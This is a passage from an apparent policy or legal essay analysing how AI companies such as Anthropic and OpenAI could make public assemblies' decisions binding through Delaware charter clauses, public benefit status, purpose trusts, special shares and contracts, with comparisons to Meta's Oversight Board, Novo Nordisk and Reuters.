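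A successful plaintiff would probably get a court order stopping sales of the product. The clause sets no fixed payment for a breach, so a company that expected a lawsuit to take two years might be tempted to earn the revenue in the meantime. Directors who knowingly allowed this would risk personal liability for bad faith.

### What public benefit status adds

Any Delaware corporation could adopt Article Nine. Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, so their directors must also balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter gives no formula for weighing these three against each other.

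The duty is easy to satisfy, however. Under section 365(b), directors meet their fiduciary duties if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose again that an assembly rejects a sales feature worth $200 million a year. The directors of an ordinary company would need to believe that obeying the assembly served the company in the long run, but the directors of a PBC could obey because they judged that the feature did more harm to users than good to stockholders, even if giving it up was unprofitable.

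The difference could matter most when somebody offers to buy the company. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's 2022 bid for Twitter. Musk offered so much money that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. A PBC's directors could also have weighed the effect on the public. Likewise, the directors of an AI company that was a PBC could refuse a buyer who intended to scrap its assemblies.

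But the same protection covers directors who ignore an assembly. They could keep the $200 million feature by arguing that the money would pay for research that benefits humanity, and a court would be very unlikely to find that no sensible person would agree. Members of the public could not challenge the decision in court, because section 365(b) also states that directors owe no duty to people on account of their interest in the public benefit. PBC status therefore allows directors to follow the public's views but does not require them to consult the public.

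PBC status also creates a small legal risk for Article Nine. Section 365(a) requires the board to balance three interests, and a court might find that a charter clause obliging directors to obey somebody else conflicts with that requirement and is therefore invalid. The company's best answer is that every charter limits what a board may choose, and that the directors still balance the three interests within those limits. This is easier to argue for Article Nine than for a general duty of obedience, because Article Nine leaves the directors free to decide whether to use an approved practice. No court seems to have considered the point.

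### Naming public deliberation as the public benefit

A company might try to close the gap by naming public deliberation as one of its public benefits. Anthropic, for example, could add to its stated benefit "and the informed participation of the public in deciding how its AI systems behave". This would probably qualify, since a public benefit is any positive effect on people, communities or interests, other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. The statute's examples include cultural, educational and scientific effects.

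The addition would still not oblige the company to convene an assembly. Participation would become one more interest for directors to balance against cost, speed or competition, and they could decide that a short online survey was enough that year. If they did convene an assembly and disliked the result, they could reject it on the grounds that following it would serve participation but harm humanity.

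Naming the benefit would still be a worthwhile supplement to Article Nine. Stockholders would find it harder to attack spending on assemblies as a waste of money, and the company would have a better answer to the argument that the Article conflicts with the balancing duty. Naming the benefit would also bring assemblies within the company's periodic report. But the obligation itself has to be in a clause that uses the word "shall" and describes something a court can check.

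### The periodic report

At least once every two years, a PBC must send its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of success. The board chooses the objectives and standards and also assesses the results. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy professor interviewed by Ortutay, doubts that people immersed in Silicon Valley would even ask the right questions about what benefits the public.

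By default, the company does not have to publish the statement, but Section 366 lets the charter or bylaws require it to do so, to issue the statement more often, or to use an outside standard or certifier. If the company had an assembly, its charter could require a yearly public list of every decision the assembly made, the deadline for acting on it, what the company did and how it tested the result. The charter could also require an independent engineer to certify that the model on sale follows the published rule, which the assembly would have little chance of checking by itself.

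These requirements belong in the charter, because on most boards the directors can rewrite the bylaws.

### Who may sue over the balancing duty

Section 367 limits lawsuits over the balancing duty to stockholders who own, individually or together, at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national exchange, owning shares worth at least $2 million is enough, even if that is less than 2%.

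Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each when it went public in November 2026. At that price, the threshold works out as follows:

$$\frac{\$2{,}000{,}000}{\$83} = 24{,}096.4$$

A plaintiff would therefore need 24,097 shares. By the end of the first day's trading, the company was worth about $1.75 trillion, so 2% of it was worth about $35 billion, or 17,500 times the $2 million threshold. The two thresholds are equal for a company worth $100 million, so the $2 million one applies to almost any listed company that people have heard of.

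Before Anthropic listed its shares, only someone who owned 2% of the company could have sued. Now thousands of investors probably can, including many pension funds and some rich individuals. An ordinary user with ten shares still cannot. A trust that held one special share with no market value couldn't either, unless richer stockholders joined it.

The old version of the section, reproduced in Justia's *Derivative suits* (2019), covered only derivative claims. The present version applies to "any action" to enforce the balancing duty, so a small stockholder can't avoid the threshold by suing in a personal capacity. Paragraph 6 of the sample clause therefore separates Article Nine from that duty. Otherwise the company could argue that the Article only explains how to carry out the balancing duty, and that a stockholder needs $2 million in shares to enforce it.

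In a large listed company, the ownership threshold is a smaller obstacle to a plaintiff than the legal standard, which is generous to directors. Under Section 365(c), a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the directors have a conflict of interest, so a standard charter clause will also protect them from damages. The charter could instead say that deliberately ignoring the public benefit counts as disloyalty, but the company might then struggle to recruit directors, and a court order under Article Nine would do more for the assembly.

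### Whether the status constrains anyone

Delaware has had PBCs since 2013, and no court there appears to have ruled that a board breached the balancing duty. It is hard to tell how many companies the duty covers. In *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026), the Grunin Center confirmed close to 7,000 benefit corporations across the United States, mostly in Colorado and New York, but found no public list for Delaware, which it expects is one of the main centres.

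The absence of rulings probably reflects who can sue, though it could also mean that directors take the duty seriously. Most PBCs are private companies, where anyone with 2% tends to be a founder or an investor who accepted the arrangement and would gain little by enforcing it. The listed ones, such as Warby Parker, Lemonade and Veeva Systems, are far smaller than Anthropic, and boards of eyewear and insurance companies rarely have to choose between the interests of their investors and those of humanity.

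Defenders of the public benefit corporation can cite *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), in which a Meta stockholder argued that the company's directors should consider the harm it did to the rest of the economy, where most of its stockholders also invest. The Court of Chancery disagreed, holding that directors of an ordinary company serve its stockholders as owners of that company. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2024–25* (2025) places the case within a wider dispute over whether ordinary corporate law already gives well-meaning boards enough freedom to serve the public. After *McRitchie*, a board that expects to make real sacrifices for the public has good reason to want the extra protection of the public benefit form.

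Critics object that the PBC form offers only protection. Carter (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argues that voluntary devices such as benefit corporations and special trusts cannot withstand the commercial pressure on AI companies. Carter proposes that Delaware create a compulsory form, the "Artificial Intelligence Corporation", with separate boards for management and technical oversight and checkpoints that a system must pass during development. Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School argues, according to Fortune (2026), that OpenAI's conversion to a PBC did not solve its underlying problem.

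The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the statute supports both Gadinis's account of what willing directors may do and Carter's concern about unwilling ones. For a company trying to bind itself, the critics have the stronger argument, because a binding promise matters only when the directors would rather break it.

### How easily a company can drop the status

Delaware used to make it harder for a company to stop being a public benefit corporation. Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) lists a section on the special votes then required to adopt or abandon the form. Removing a company's public benefit provisions took two-thirds of its outstanding stock. In 2020 the legislature repealed those requirements, and the ordinary majority under section 242 now applies to both adopting and abandoning the form. This made the form more attractive to established companies, and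 Veeva converted the next year. But it also made the form easier to abandon, and founders with 50.1% of the votes now need only the board's agreement to do so, unless their charter sets a higher threshold.

Musk's AI company, xAI, shows that a company can give up benefit corporation status without the public noticing. It incorporated in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada's rules were stricter than Delaware's in one respect, since The Decoder reported that xAI had to have an outsider assess its impact every year and had to publish a report. According to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, xAI gave up the status in May 2024, while Musk was in litigation with OpenAI. The public learned of it the following year, when CNBC reported on the state's records.

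A listed company could not do this as quietly, because it would have to send its stockholders the proposed amendment and hold a vote. But if a few insiders held most of the votes, they could still approve the change.

A company can restore the old protection, or exceed it, by requiring 80% of the votes to remove either its public benefit provisions or Article Nine. Either should also be able to survive without the other. Article Nine rests on the general power to write management clauses, so it would still bind the company if it became an ordinary corporation. But the directors would no longer have the legal permission to put the public's interests ahead of profit that public benefit corporations give them, so they would have a strong incentive to read "designed to change users' political opinions" as narrowly as a court would allow.

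## Trusts and foundations that hold power over the board

Directors interpret the clauses in a company's charter, so much depends on who chooses the directors. In most companies the stockholders do, and they usually want profits. A company can instead give some or all of that power to a trust or a charitable foundation with a different aim. Anthropic has done this with a trust and OpenAI with a foundation, though neither body answers to the public.

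### How a purpose trust works

In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust serves an aim instead, so there are no such people to sue. Courts traditionally refused to recognise purpose trusts unless the aim was charitable, because nobody could enforce them. Delaware's trust statute now allows non-charitable purpose trusts and lets the founding document name someone to enforce them.

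The clothing company Patagonia has one of the simplest versions. In 2022 its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave all the voting stock, 2% of the total, to a purpose trust. They gave the other 98% to a non-profit that spends the dividends on environmental causes. The trustees therefore control every stockholder vote.

An AI company that needs outside investors is unlikely to give a trust full control. But Delaware law lets a charter create a class of shares with the right to elect particular directors, and the class can consist of one share with no claim on profits. If the company gives that share to a purpose trust, the trustees can choose those directors, while investors keep their claim on profits and their other votes.

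### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic wrote an early version of its trust into the documents for a 2021 funding round, when the company was small, and announced the present design in 2023. The trust would at first elect one of five directors, and within four years a majority. Anthropic chose this gradual schedule because it wanted time to correct mistakes and expected outside checks to matter more as its models became more powerful.

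The trust has five seats. Its trustees own no stock in the company, as Anthropic (2026) stressed when former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined them in the summer. The company's board chose the first five trustees, and the trustees have since appointed their own successors. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

The company has some influence over these appointments. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who worked on the trust's design as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive before appointing anyone. The trustees must also notify the board's nominating committee, which includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

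The original trustees included Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. The only one of them left is the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity. The other trustees are now a physicist, the head of a national security think tank, and Bernanke. One seat was vacant in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

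The trust's power comes from a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. One of those four seats has an additional approval requirement (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Anthropic must also give the trust advance notice of certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to another party. Trustees may ask the company for information, though it can withhold some, for example to protect customers' secrets.

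Trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They could not write a rule on AI persuasion themselves, but could only appoint directors who might want one and remove directors who would not enforce it.

A trust that can appoint directors also has to use that power. Jay Kreps, a director appointed by Anthropic's trust, resigned in May 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), found his seat still empty on 7 October. The trust had the right to choose a majority of the board but had gone more than four months without one. The board then had three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by stockholders, and the chief executive could break a tie.

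Morley and colleagues write that the company itself and groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough can enforce the trust. Users and the wider public cannot enforce it. If the trustees neglected humanity's interests in favour of profit, most of the people entitled to sue them would have gained from that decision.

### What changed when Anthropic went public

Before its offering in November 2026, Anthropic reorganised its stock into five classes.

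| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
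| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | No |

The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose and decides most other questions that go to stockholders, so the co-founders normally control both. Directing the Class F share takes a majority of them, or four of the seven while all remain. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if they cannot agree, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders. The public investors would then in effect decide.

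The Class F share disappears once the co-founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. Class A holders would then control the whole general vote. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would also divide into three groups with three-year terms, so an investor who acquired most of the votes could replace only some of the directors each year. The trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz says the founders "largely run" the company until the Class F share disappears, and he expects the trust to run it after that.

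### Who can override the trust

The trust's designers let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change it without the trustees' agreement. Morley and colleagues described this route and two others in 2023. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained its board majority, with the directors.

For that last route, Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026) reports that the threshold rose from 75% to 85% of the voting power in November 2025. The count excluded the trust's own stock and non-voting preferred stock. The charter also offered another route that depended on the founders' shares. Press reports of an 85% rule match this older charter, so they are poor evidence of the rule after the offering.

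Anthropic amended the charter in September 2026, and loops found nothing in the new text that let stockholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its registration statement on 26 October.

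Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This would explain why Anthropic created a class of employee stock that votes on so little else. If this reading is right, four founders could commit the Class F share, but they would also need whatever majority of Class E the agreement requires. Neither founders nor employees could act alone, and public investors would have no say.

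The arithmetic is different if an 85% threshold still applies and the Class F share counts towards it. The founders would need this proportion of the Class A votes:

$$\frac{85 - 50.1}{49.9} = 69.9\%$$

The seven founders already hold some of those votes. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company. Amazon, Google and the Public Benefit Fund hold about a third of the company in stock that mostly cannot vote, so the founders' shares carry around 15% of the Class A vote. To reach 85%, they would need about 65% of the remaining Class A votes.

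Both rules would let the founders protect the trust from everyone else, because the others have only 49.9% of the general vote. The rules differ in whose help the founders would need to remove the trust. Employees work for the founders and own stock, so requiring a vote of employees could be a weaker safeguard than requiring the approval of 65% of outside investors, many of whom would need persuading that the change was worthwhile. But employees may have joined because they believe in the mission, which is rarely why investors buy shares.

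If an override needs the Class F share's vote, it may become impossible once that share no longer exists, unless the agreement substitutes another vote. Anthropic has also planned for the end of the Class T share. KSL quotes the company as aiming to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change" and reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

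Critics have long argued that an override weakens the trust even if nobody uses it, because trustees who know that others can remove their powers will avoid provoking them. They also objected to the secrecy, because nobody could judge the threat without knowing the percentages. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) calls the trust opaque and says it can stop company decisions. The second claim seems too strong, because the trust acts mainly by choosing directors. Publishing the agreement answers much of the complaint about secrecy but not the one about weakness.

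The company says in its defence that the trust is an experiment and that few people get such a design right at the first attempt. Its lawyers call the stockholders' route a "failsafe" against the trustees. The worry is reasonable, because five people who choose their own successors could become eccentric or captured, and without a remedy the company would be stuck with them. But the failsafe is held by the people the trust is meant to restrain, so it also protects them from the trust. An assembly could hold that power instead. If the trustees went wrong, the founders could ask it to replace them, and would have to explain why to people who did not work for them.

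### The OpenAI Foundation and the November 2023 crisis

OpenAI's non-profit parent has more formal power than Anthropic's trust. OpenAI reorganised on 28 October 2025 under agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. The foundation can appoint and remove all of the company's directors, and its safety and security committee can demand safeguards and stop the release of a model.

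According to Fortune, a paper comparing Anthropic's and OpenAI's structures identifies the investors' power to terminate Anthropic's trust as the key difference, but still presents Anthropic's as the better model.

One weakness of the foundation is that it has few independent directors. When the reorganisation took effect, seven of its eight directors also sat on the company's board, so the foundation could overrule the company only if those directors reversed their own decisions. The foundation also holds most of its wealth in OpenAI stock. A decision that reduced the company's value by $10 billion would leave the foundation with about $2.6 billion less for charity, and its directors could persuade themselves that this loss would do more harm than the decision would prevent.

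Events at OpenAI in November 2023 tested how much power formal control gives a board. The non-profit's board then governed the whole organisation, and investors had no seats on it. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, and gave almost no further explanation.

Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. The crisis had also put in doubt a share sale, valuing the company at $86 billion, in which many of them expected to sell soon. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

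OpenAI's board failed to keep Altman out because the company would have been worth little without its employees, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Nobody had shown that the board lacked the legal power to dismiss him. The directors did win some concessions. Altman stayed off the new board at first, and a law firm investigated the dismissal. In March 2024 OpenAI said the firm had found that the board acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He then rejoined the board.

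Such control can work. In October 2025 the foundation that holds about three-quarters of the votes in the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk disagreed with the company's board about how quickly to change the board's membership. The chairman and six other directors left, and the foundation's chairman took over as chairman of the company. Novo's staff did not threaten to leave for a competitor. The foundation also wanted the company to perform better commercially, so Novo's investors had less to fear than OpenAI's did.

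An assembly's decision would usually put less strain on a company than dismissing a popular chief executive. Few engineers would resign because the public had banned one persuasive sales feature. But if an assembly delayed a major release, employees whose savings were mostly in company stock might threaten to leave, much as OpenAI's did. Anthropic gives its employees some of this power formally, through voting stock. Rijo reports that employees lose this stock if they join a rival, so anyone who carried out the threat that defeated OpenAI's board would lose their vote. That loss would be small compared with a rival's pay offer, since the stock has no financial value.

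### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

DeepMind, a British AI laboratory, sought independent oversight after Google bought it in 2014. Google had agreed to create an ethics board as part of the deal, but never revealed who sat on it. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for a structure like a non-profit's, with independent trustees, because they thought no single company should control the most powerful AI. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

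DeepMind had little to bargain with by then. Google owned all its shares and paid for its research. In 2019, DeepMind lost £477 million, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. A subsidiary's managers can propose a trust, but only the parent can give it a share with real power.

Anthropic wrote the first version of its trust into its investment documents in 2021, when investors could still accept the terms or decline to invest. A company that wants to answer to an assembly has the same reason to act early. Investors who buy shares after the arrangement is in place will find it harder to complain about it, and the company will have more choice of investors before its computing bills become very large.

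### Whether mission structures drift towards profit

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales (2017) used the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of companies to abandon social aims when somebody can make money from the change. In their main example, a bidder buys a company that sacrifices profit for a good cause, ends the sacrifice and keeps the extra profit. Each stockholder may dislike the result but sell anyway, because one person's refusal would not stop the takeover.

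Special shares can block that route, because a bidder who buys all of Anthropic's Class A stock still cannot replace the directors the trust elects. But financing can also cause drift. A company that needs money every year has to offer terms investors will accept, and investors can ask for looser restrictions each time. OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and in 2025 it removed such caps. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public, a critic quoted in Fortune would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to relax the 2025 agreement too.

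Anthropic's record is more mixed. It gave the trust the right to elect a board majority, as it had promised, and its largest business partners bought stock without votes. But it gave the founders a majority of the general vote. Zinner reports that the company kept about $117 billion from its offering and a private sale, against roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Its suppliers have contractual rights over when it can draw on their financing, though Zinner notes this does not show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure the company.

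Danish foundations are the best evidence against the argument that drift is inevitable. Foundations have controlled Carlsberg and the predecessors of Novo Nordisk for generations. But those companies have mostly paid for their growth out of profits, and a foundation that owns a brewer seldom has to choose between its mission and the company's survival. The drift argument seems strongest for a company that must keep raising money to compete, as every leading AI company without a rich parent must.

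An assembly should be less prone to drift than a permanent board, because its members have no special stake, meet for a few weekends and never have to seek reappointment. But someone has to make their decision legally binding, and whoever does that will face the pressure.

### Connecting a trust to an assembly

Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors choose their own successors, and neither group has to follow the public's views. Meta's trust for its Oversight Board funds the Oversight Board but cannot elect Meta's directors. An assembly could instruct a trust or choose its trustees, or the trust could hold a share whose only right is to block departures from the assembly's decisions.

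Delaware law lets a trust agreement require trustees to follow an outside adviser's directions. Trustees who obey are generally liable only for wilful misconduct. The agreement can also state that the adviser has no fiduciary duties. If an assembly were the adviser, this would free its members from the legal risks of exercising a board's powers directly.

Trustees like Anthropic's can only hire and dismiss directors. If the directors kept a sales feature that an assembly had banned, the assembly could instruct the trustees to replace them. All four of the trust's directors would then have to vote for the ban, because if one voted against it, the ban would lose four to three. Under *Abercrombie*, the trust could not safely ask candidates to promise their votes.

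Replacing most of a board over one chatbot feature would also be disproportionate, so directors might reasonably doubt that the trustees would carry out the instruction, or that staff and investors would tolerate it. Instructions would work better as a response to repeated defiance. The agreement could require the trustees to remove any director who had voted to ignore two valid decisions within three years. Such a clause needs care, because the *Abercrombie* agreement also had a removal clause. It is legally safer for a stockholder to decide how to vote its own share than for directors to agree how to vote at board meetings, but a court might look at the effect of the whole arrangement.

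The trust's purpose would also have to change. Anthropic's trustees must use their powers to serve the same three-way balance that binds its directors, so a trustee who thought an assembly's decision was bad for humanity could not safely obey it. The new agreement would have to make carrying out the assembly's lawful decisions the trust's purpose, or at least an express exception to the balancing. It could also let people elected by the assembly enforce the trust in court, instead of leaving enforcement to the company and its large stockholders.

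Letting an assembly choose the trustees raises fewer legal problems, because the trustees and directors would keep their independent judgment. An independent organiser could recruit candidates, and the assembly could question them over a weekend before voting. People without technical training may be better at judging whether a candidate is honest and independent than at writing rules for a model.

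Anthropic could start by letting the assembly fill the fifth trustee seat, which was vacant when the company filed its prospectus. If the assembly filled one more seat each year, its choices would be a majority of the trustees by the third year. The agreement would have to stop the other trustees from deciding who holds those seats when terms end, because terms currently last one year and trustees who disliked the assembly's choice could then appoint somebody else. The present trustees also shouldn't informally promise to appoint whomever an assembly picks, since they have their own duty to decide who would serve the trust's purpose.

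The drawback is that the public would be several steps removed from the product. The assembly would choose trustees, who would choose directors, who would supervise the managers responsible for a rule on persuasion. People at each step could disagree with the public in good faith. A trustee's duty is to the trust's purpose, so the assembly could not make its favourite candidate promise to ban a feature. The public would have real influence over who governs the company, but an assembly's decision on a particular rule would remain advisory.

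**A share that can only block.** A company could issue one share with no dividends and no vote on directors, and give it to a purpose trust. The charter might include a clause like this:

> After an Assembly's decision on political persuasion takes effect, the Corporation shall not offer any product that departs from that decision unless the holder of the Class P share consents.

The trust agreement would then forbid the trustee to consent unless a later assembly had approved the departure. The trustee would have almost nothing to decide, so a professional trust company could do the job, with little to fear from lawsuits if it followed the agreement.

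Single shares of this kind have worked in other industries. When Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the US government received one "golden share" with a veto over matters such as moving the headquarters or closing plants. A few months later, the government objected to US Steel's plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, and the company dropped it. The government has many other ways to hurt a steel company, so a company would probably not yield as quickly to an ordinary trust.

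The news agency Reuters shows the risk of giving the holder more discretion. It listed its shares in 1984 and gave a special share to a company whose directors were to protect the agency's independence. One of the rules they guarded barred any single owner from holding 15% or more. In 2008 the directors let the Thomson family's company take about 53% of the merged Thomson Reuters because they believed it would respect the agency's principles. They may well have been right, but if people can waive a restriction whenever they think it wise, its strength depends on their judgment when the most money is at stake.

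The class vote described earlier would make the blocking share hard to abolish, but the charter should state that this protection also applies to mergers. In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft* (1989), Delaware's courts held that a class of stockholders had no separate vote when a merger changed its rights. In *Elliott v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the class did have a vote, because the charter mentioned changes "by merger, consolidation or otherwise".

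Like Article Nine, the blocking share cannot make the company build anything. But its clause covers products already on sale, so if an assembly attached a condition to one, the company would have to meet the condition or withdraw the product. The charter would also need to include the emergency power to suspend a dangerous practice.

The trustee would also have to discover a breach and be able to pay for a lawsuit. The company should therefore fund the trust several years in advance, because a trustee that depended on annual payments from the company would have a good reason not to look closely for breaches. The company should also give the trust the right to have an independent engineer test the model.

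For a rule on persuasion, the blocking share is the best of these options because it acts directly on the product, requires little of the trustee and leaves the directors free to run the rest of the business. Choosing trustees suits broader questions that no assembly can settle in a single sentence, such as how much risk the company should take with its next model. A company could do both if it kept the blocking share in a separate trust, so that nobody had to both enforce an assembly's decision and judge whether it was wise.

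## Contracts that make an outside body's ruling binding

A contract can require a company to pay for an assembly, publish a new rule or meet a deadline, and can give somebody outside the company the right to sue if it doesn't. A blocking share can keep a product off the market, but it can't make the company do any of these things.

A published policy rarely gives anyone that right. From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safety measures. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, says this pledge "virtually disappeared" in February 2026. Anthropic's chief scientist explained that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic had not made the promise to any particular party,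 so it could change it without anyone's consent.

### What turns a pledge into a contract

A contract needs a counterparty who accepts the promise and can hold the company to it. The counterparty must usually give something in exchange, called consideration. The terms must be definite enough for a court to tell whether the company has broken them, and there must be a remedy the court can order.

An independent non-profit could provide its side of the exchange by promising to recruit an assembly, run its meetings and publish its decisions. Courts rarely ask whether an exchange is fair, so a token payment might be enough, but real services are safer. They also make the agreement look more like the commercial contracts that Delaware's courts have left in place in cases about directors' powers. In English law, a promise in a deed (a formal, witnessed document) is binding without any exchange.

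The parties don't need to know what the assembly will decide, provided they agree on how it will decide and on which subjects. Commercial contracts often let an outsider settle a question this way. In *Kihlberg v. United States* (1878), the army paid a haulier by distance, and the contract let an army quartermaster fix the distances. The haulier complained that the quartermaster's figures were too low. The Supreme Court held him to those figures because he had agreed to accept them, and nobody had shown fraud or a mistake gross enough to imply bad faith. A contract with an assembly could adopt the same standard, so that the company could challenge a vote for fraud or bad faith but not because it disliked the result.

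A plaintiff in Delaware usually has three years to sue for breach of contract, but a written contract involving at least $100,000 can extend this limit to as long as 20 years. The longer period would help a plaintiff if the company had hidden a breach inside a model.

### Who should hold the promise

The holder of a promise can usually also release the company from it. The best holder is therefore someone who wants to enforce the promise and has little to gain from giving it up.

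| Holder | Motive to sue | Readiness to waive |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Weak, because each loses very little | High in practice, because most people accept new terms of service without reading them |
| A large customer | Strong if the breach harms its own business | High, because it may prefer a discount |
| Investors | Weak if the breach increases profits | High, for the same reason |
| A foundation or other non-profit | Strong if enforcement is its main purpose and it can afford to sue | Low, unless it needs the company's money every year |
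| A government | Varies with who is in office | High if it wants something else from the company |

A company could promise in its terms of service to obey an assembly, but such terms usually let the company change them. In the United States, they also commonly require private arbitration and bar class actions. Few people would go to arbitration alone over how a chatbot handles political topics.

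A newspaper that uses a chatbot to answer its readers' questions would have a better reason to sue, because a biased model could damage its reputation. But it could switch suppliers or accept a discount instead. A government has more power, but it may want the opposite of what the assembly decided. If Anthropic had promised the Pentagon not to allow mass surveillance, the Pentagon could have waived that promise in 2026.

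The best main holder of the promise is a non-profit created for that purpose. Its founding documents should forbid it from waiving or weakening the promise unless a later assembly agrees, and it should own a share in the company so that it can use section 122(18). A large customer could hold a parallel promise, which would add a plaintiff with money and a commercial reason to sue.

### Rights for people who did not sign

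A person who did not sign a contract can sometimes enforce it as a third-party beneficiary. Delaware courts ask whether the parties intended to benefit that person and whether the benefit was a material part of their purpose in making the contract. Someone who would benefit only incidentally from the company's performance cannot enforce it.

Members of the public usually fall into the second group unless the contract clearly puts them in the first. In *Martinez v. Socoma* (1974), companies had taken federal money and promised to train and hire unemployed people in East Los Angeles. Residents sued, alleging that the companies had broken that promise. The California Supreme Court held that the residents could not enforce the contracts, even though the jobs were meant for them.

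An agreement with an assembly should therefore name its beneficiaries and state that they may sue. Naming the whole public would expose the company to millions of possible plaintiffs, and few boards would sign such an agreement. The small group that an assembly elects before it disperses would be a better choice. Its members know what the assembly meant, and they would still have a claim if the non-profit became reluctant to sue or ran out of money.

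These rights also make a contract harder to cancel. Two parties can usually amend their agreement whenever both want to, even if the agreement forbids it. In most of the United States, they can no longer take away a beneficiary's rights once that person has accepted them, relied on them or sued. Britain's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 has a similar rule and expressly covers beneficiaries who did not exist when the parties signed, which suits an assembly nobody has yet chosen. The contract should require elected members to accept their rights in writing on the day they take office.

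### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has the longest experience of following an outside body's rulings by agreement. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, committed $130 million to an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, and it added $150 million in 2022. The trust owns a company that employs the Board's staff and pays its members. A charter sets out the Board's powers, and bylaws cover procedures and deadlines. Meta can amend the charter only if the trustees and a majority of the Board agree.

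Under the charter, Meta must carry out the Board's decision on an individual post unless doing so could break the law. The bylaws give it seven days. Meta extends the ruling to identical posts in a similar context only where it finds this technically and operationally feasible. The Board can also recommend policy changes, but Meta only has to consider them and reply publicly within 60 days.

A 2023 case showed the difference between the Oversight Board's binding orders and its recommendations. Meta had left up a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence, because it considered the video newsworthy. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

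Meta seems never to have openly refused a binding ruling. According to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, the Board also made more than 300 policy recommendations between 2020 and 2025, and Meta implemented about 75% of them. That is a high rate for advice, but it counts a minor change to a help page the same as a change to the rules on hate speech. Just Security credits part of the Board's influence to a committee that tracks and publishes what Meta does with each recommendation.

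But the binding rulings have been easy for Meta to obey, since restoring or removing a post takes almost no effort, and the company kept the larger decisions for itself. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful conduct without first consulting the Board. The Board later criticised Meta for acting hastily and for not publishing a human rights assessment. Meta had broken no promise, because the charter did not require it to consult the Board before changing a policy.

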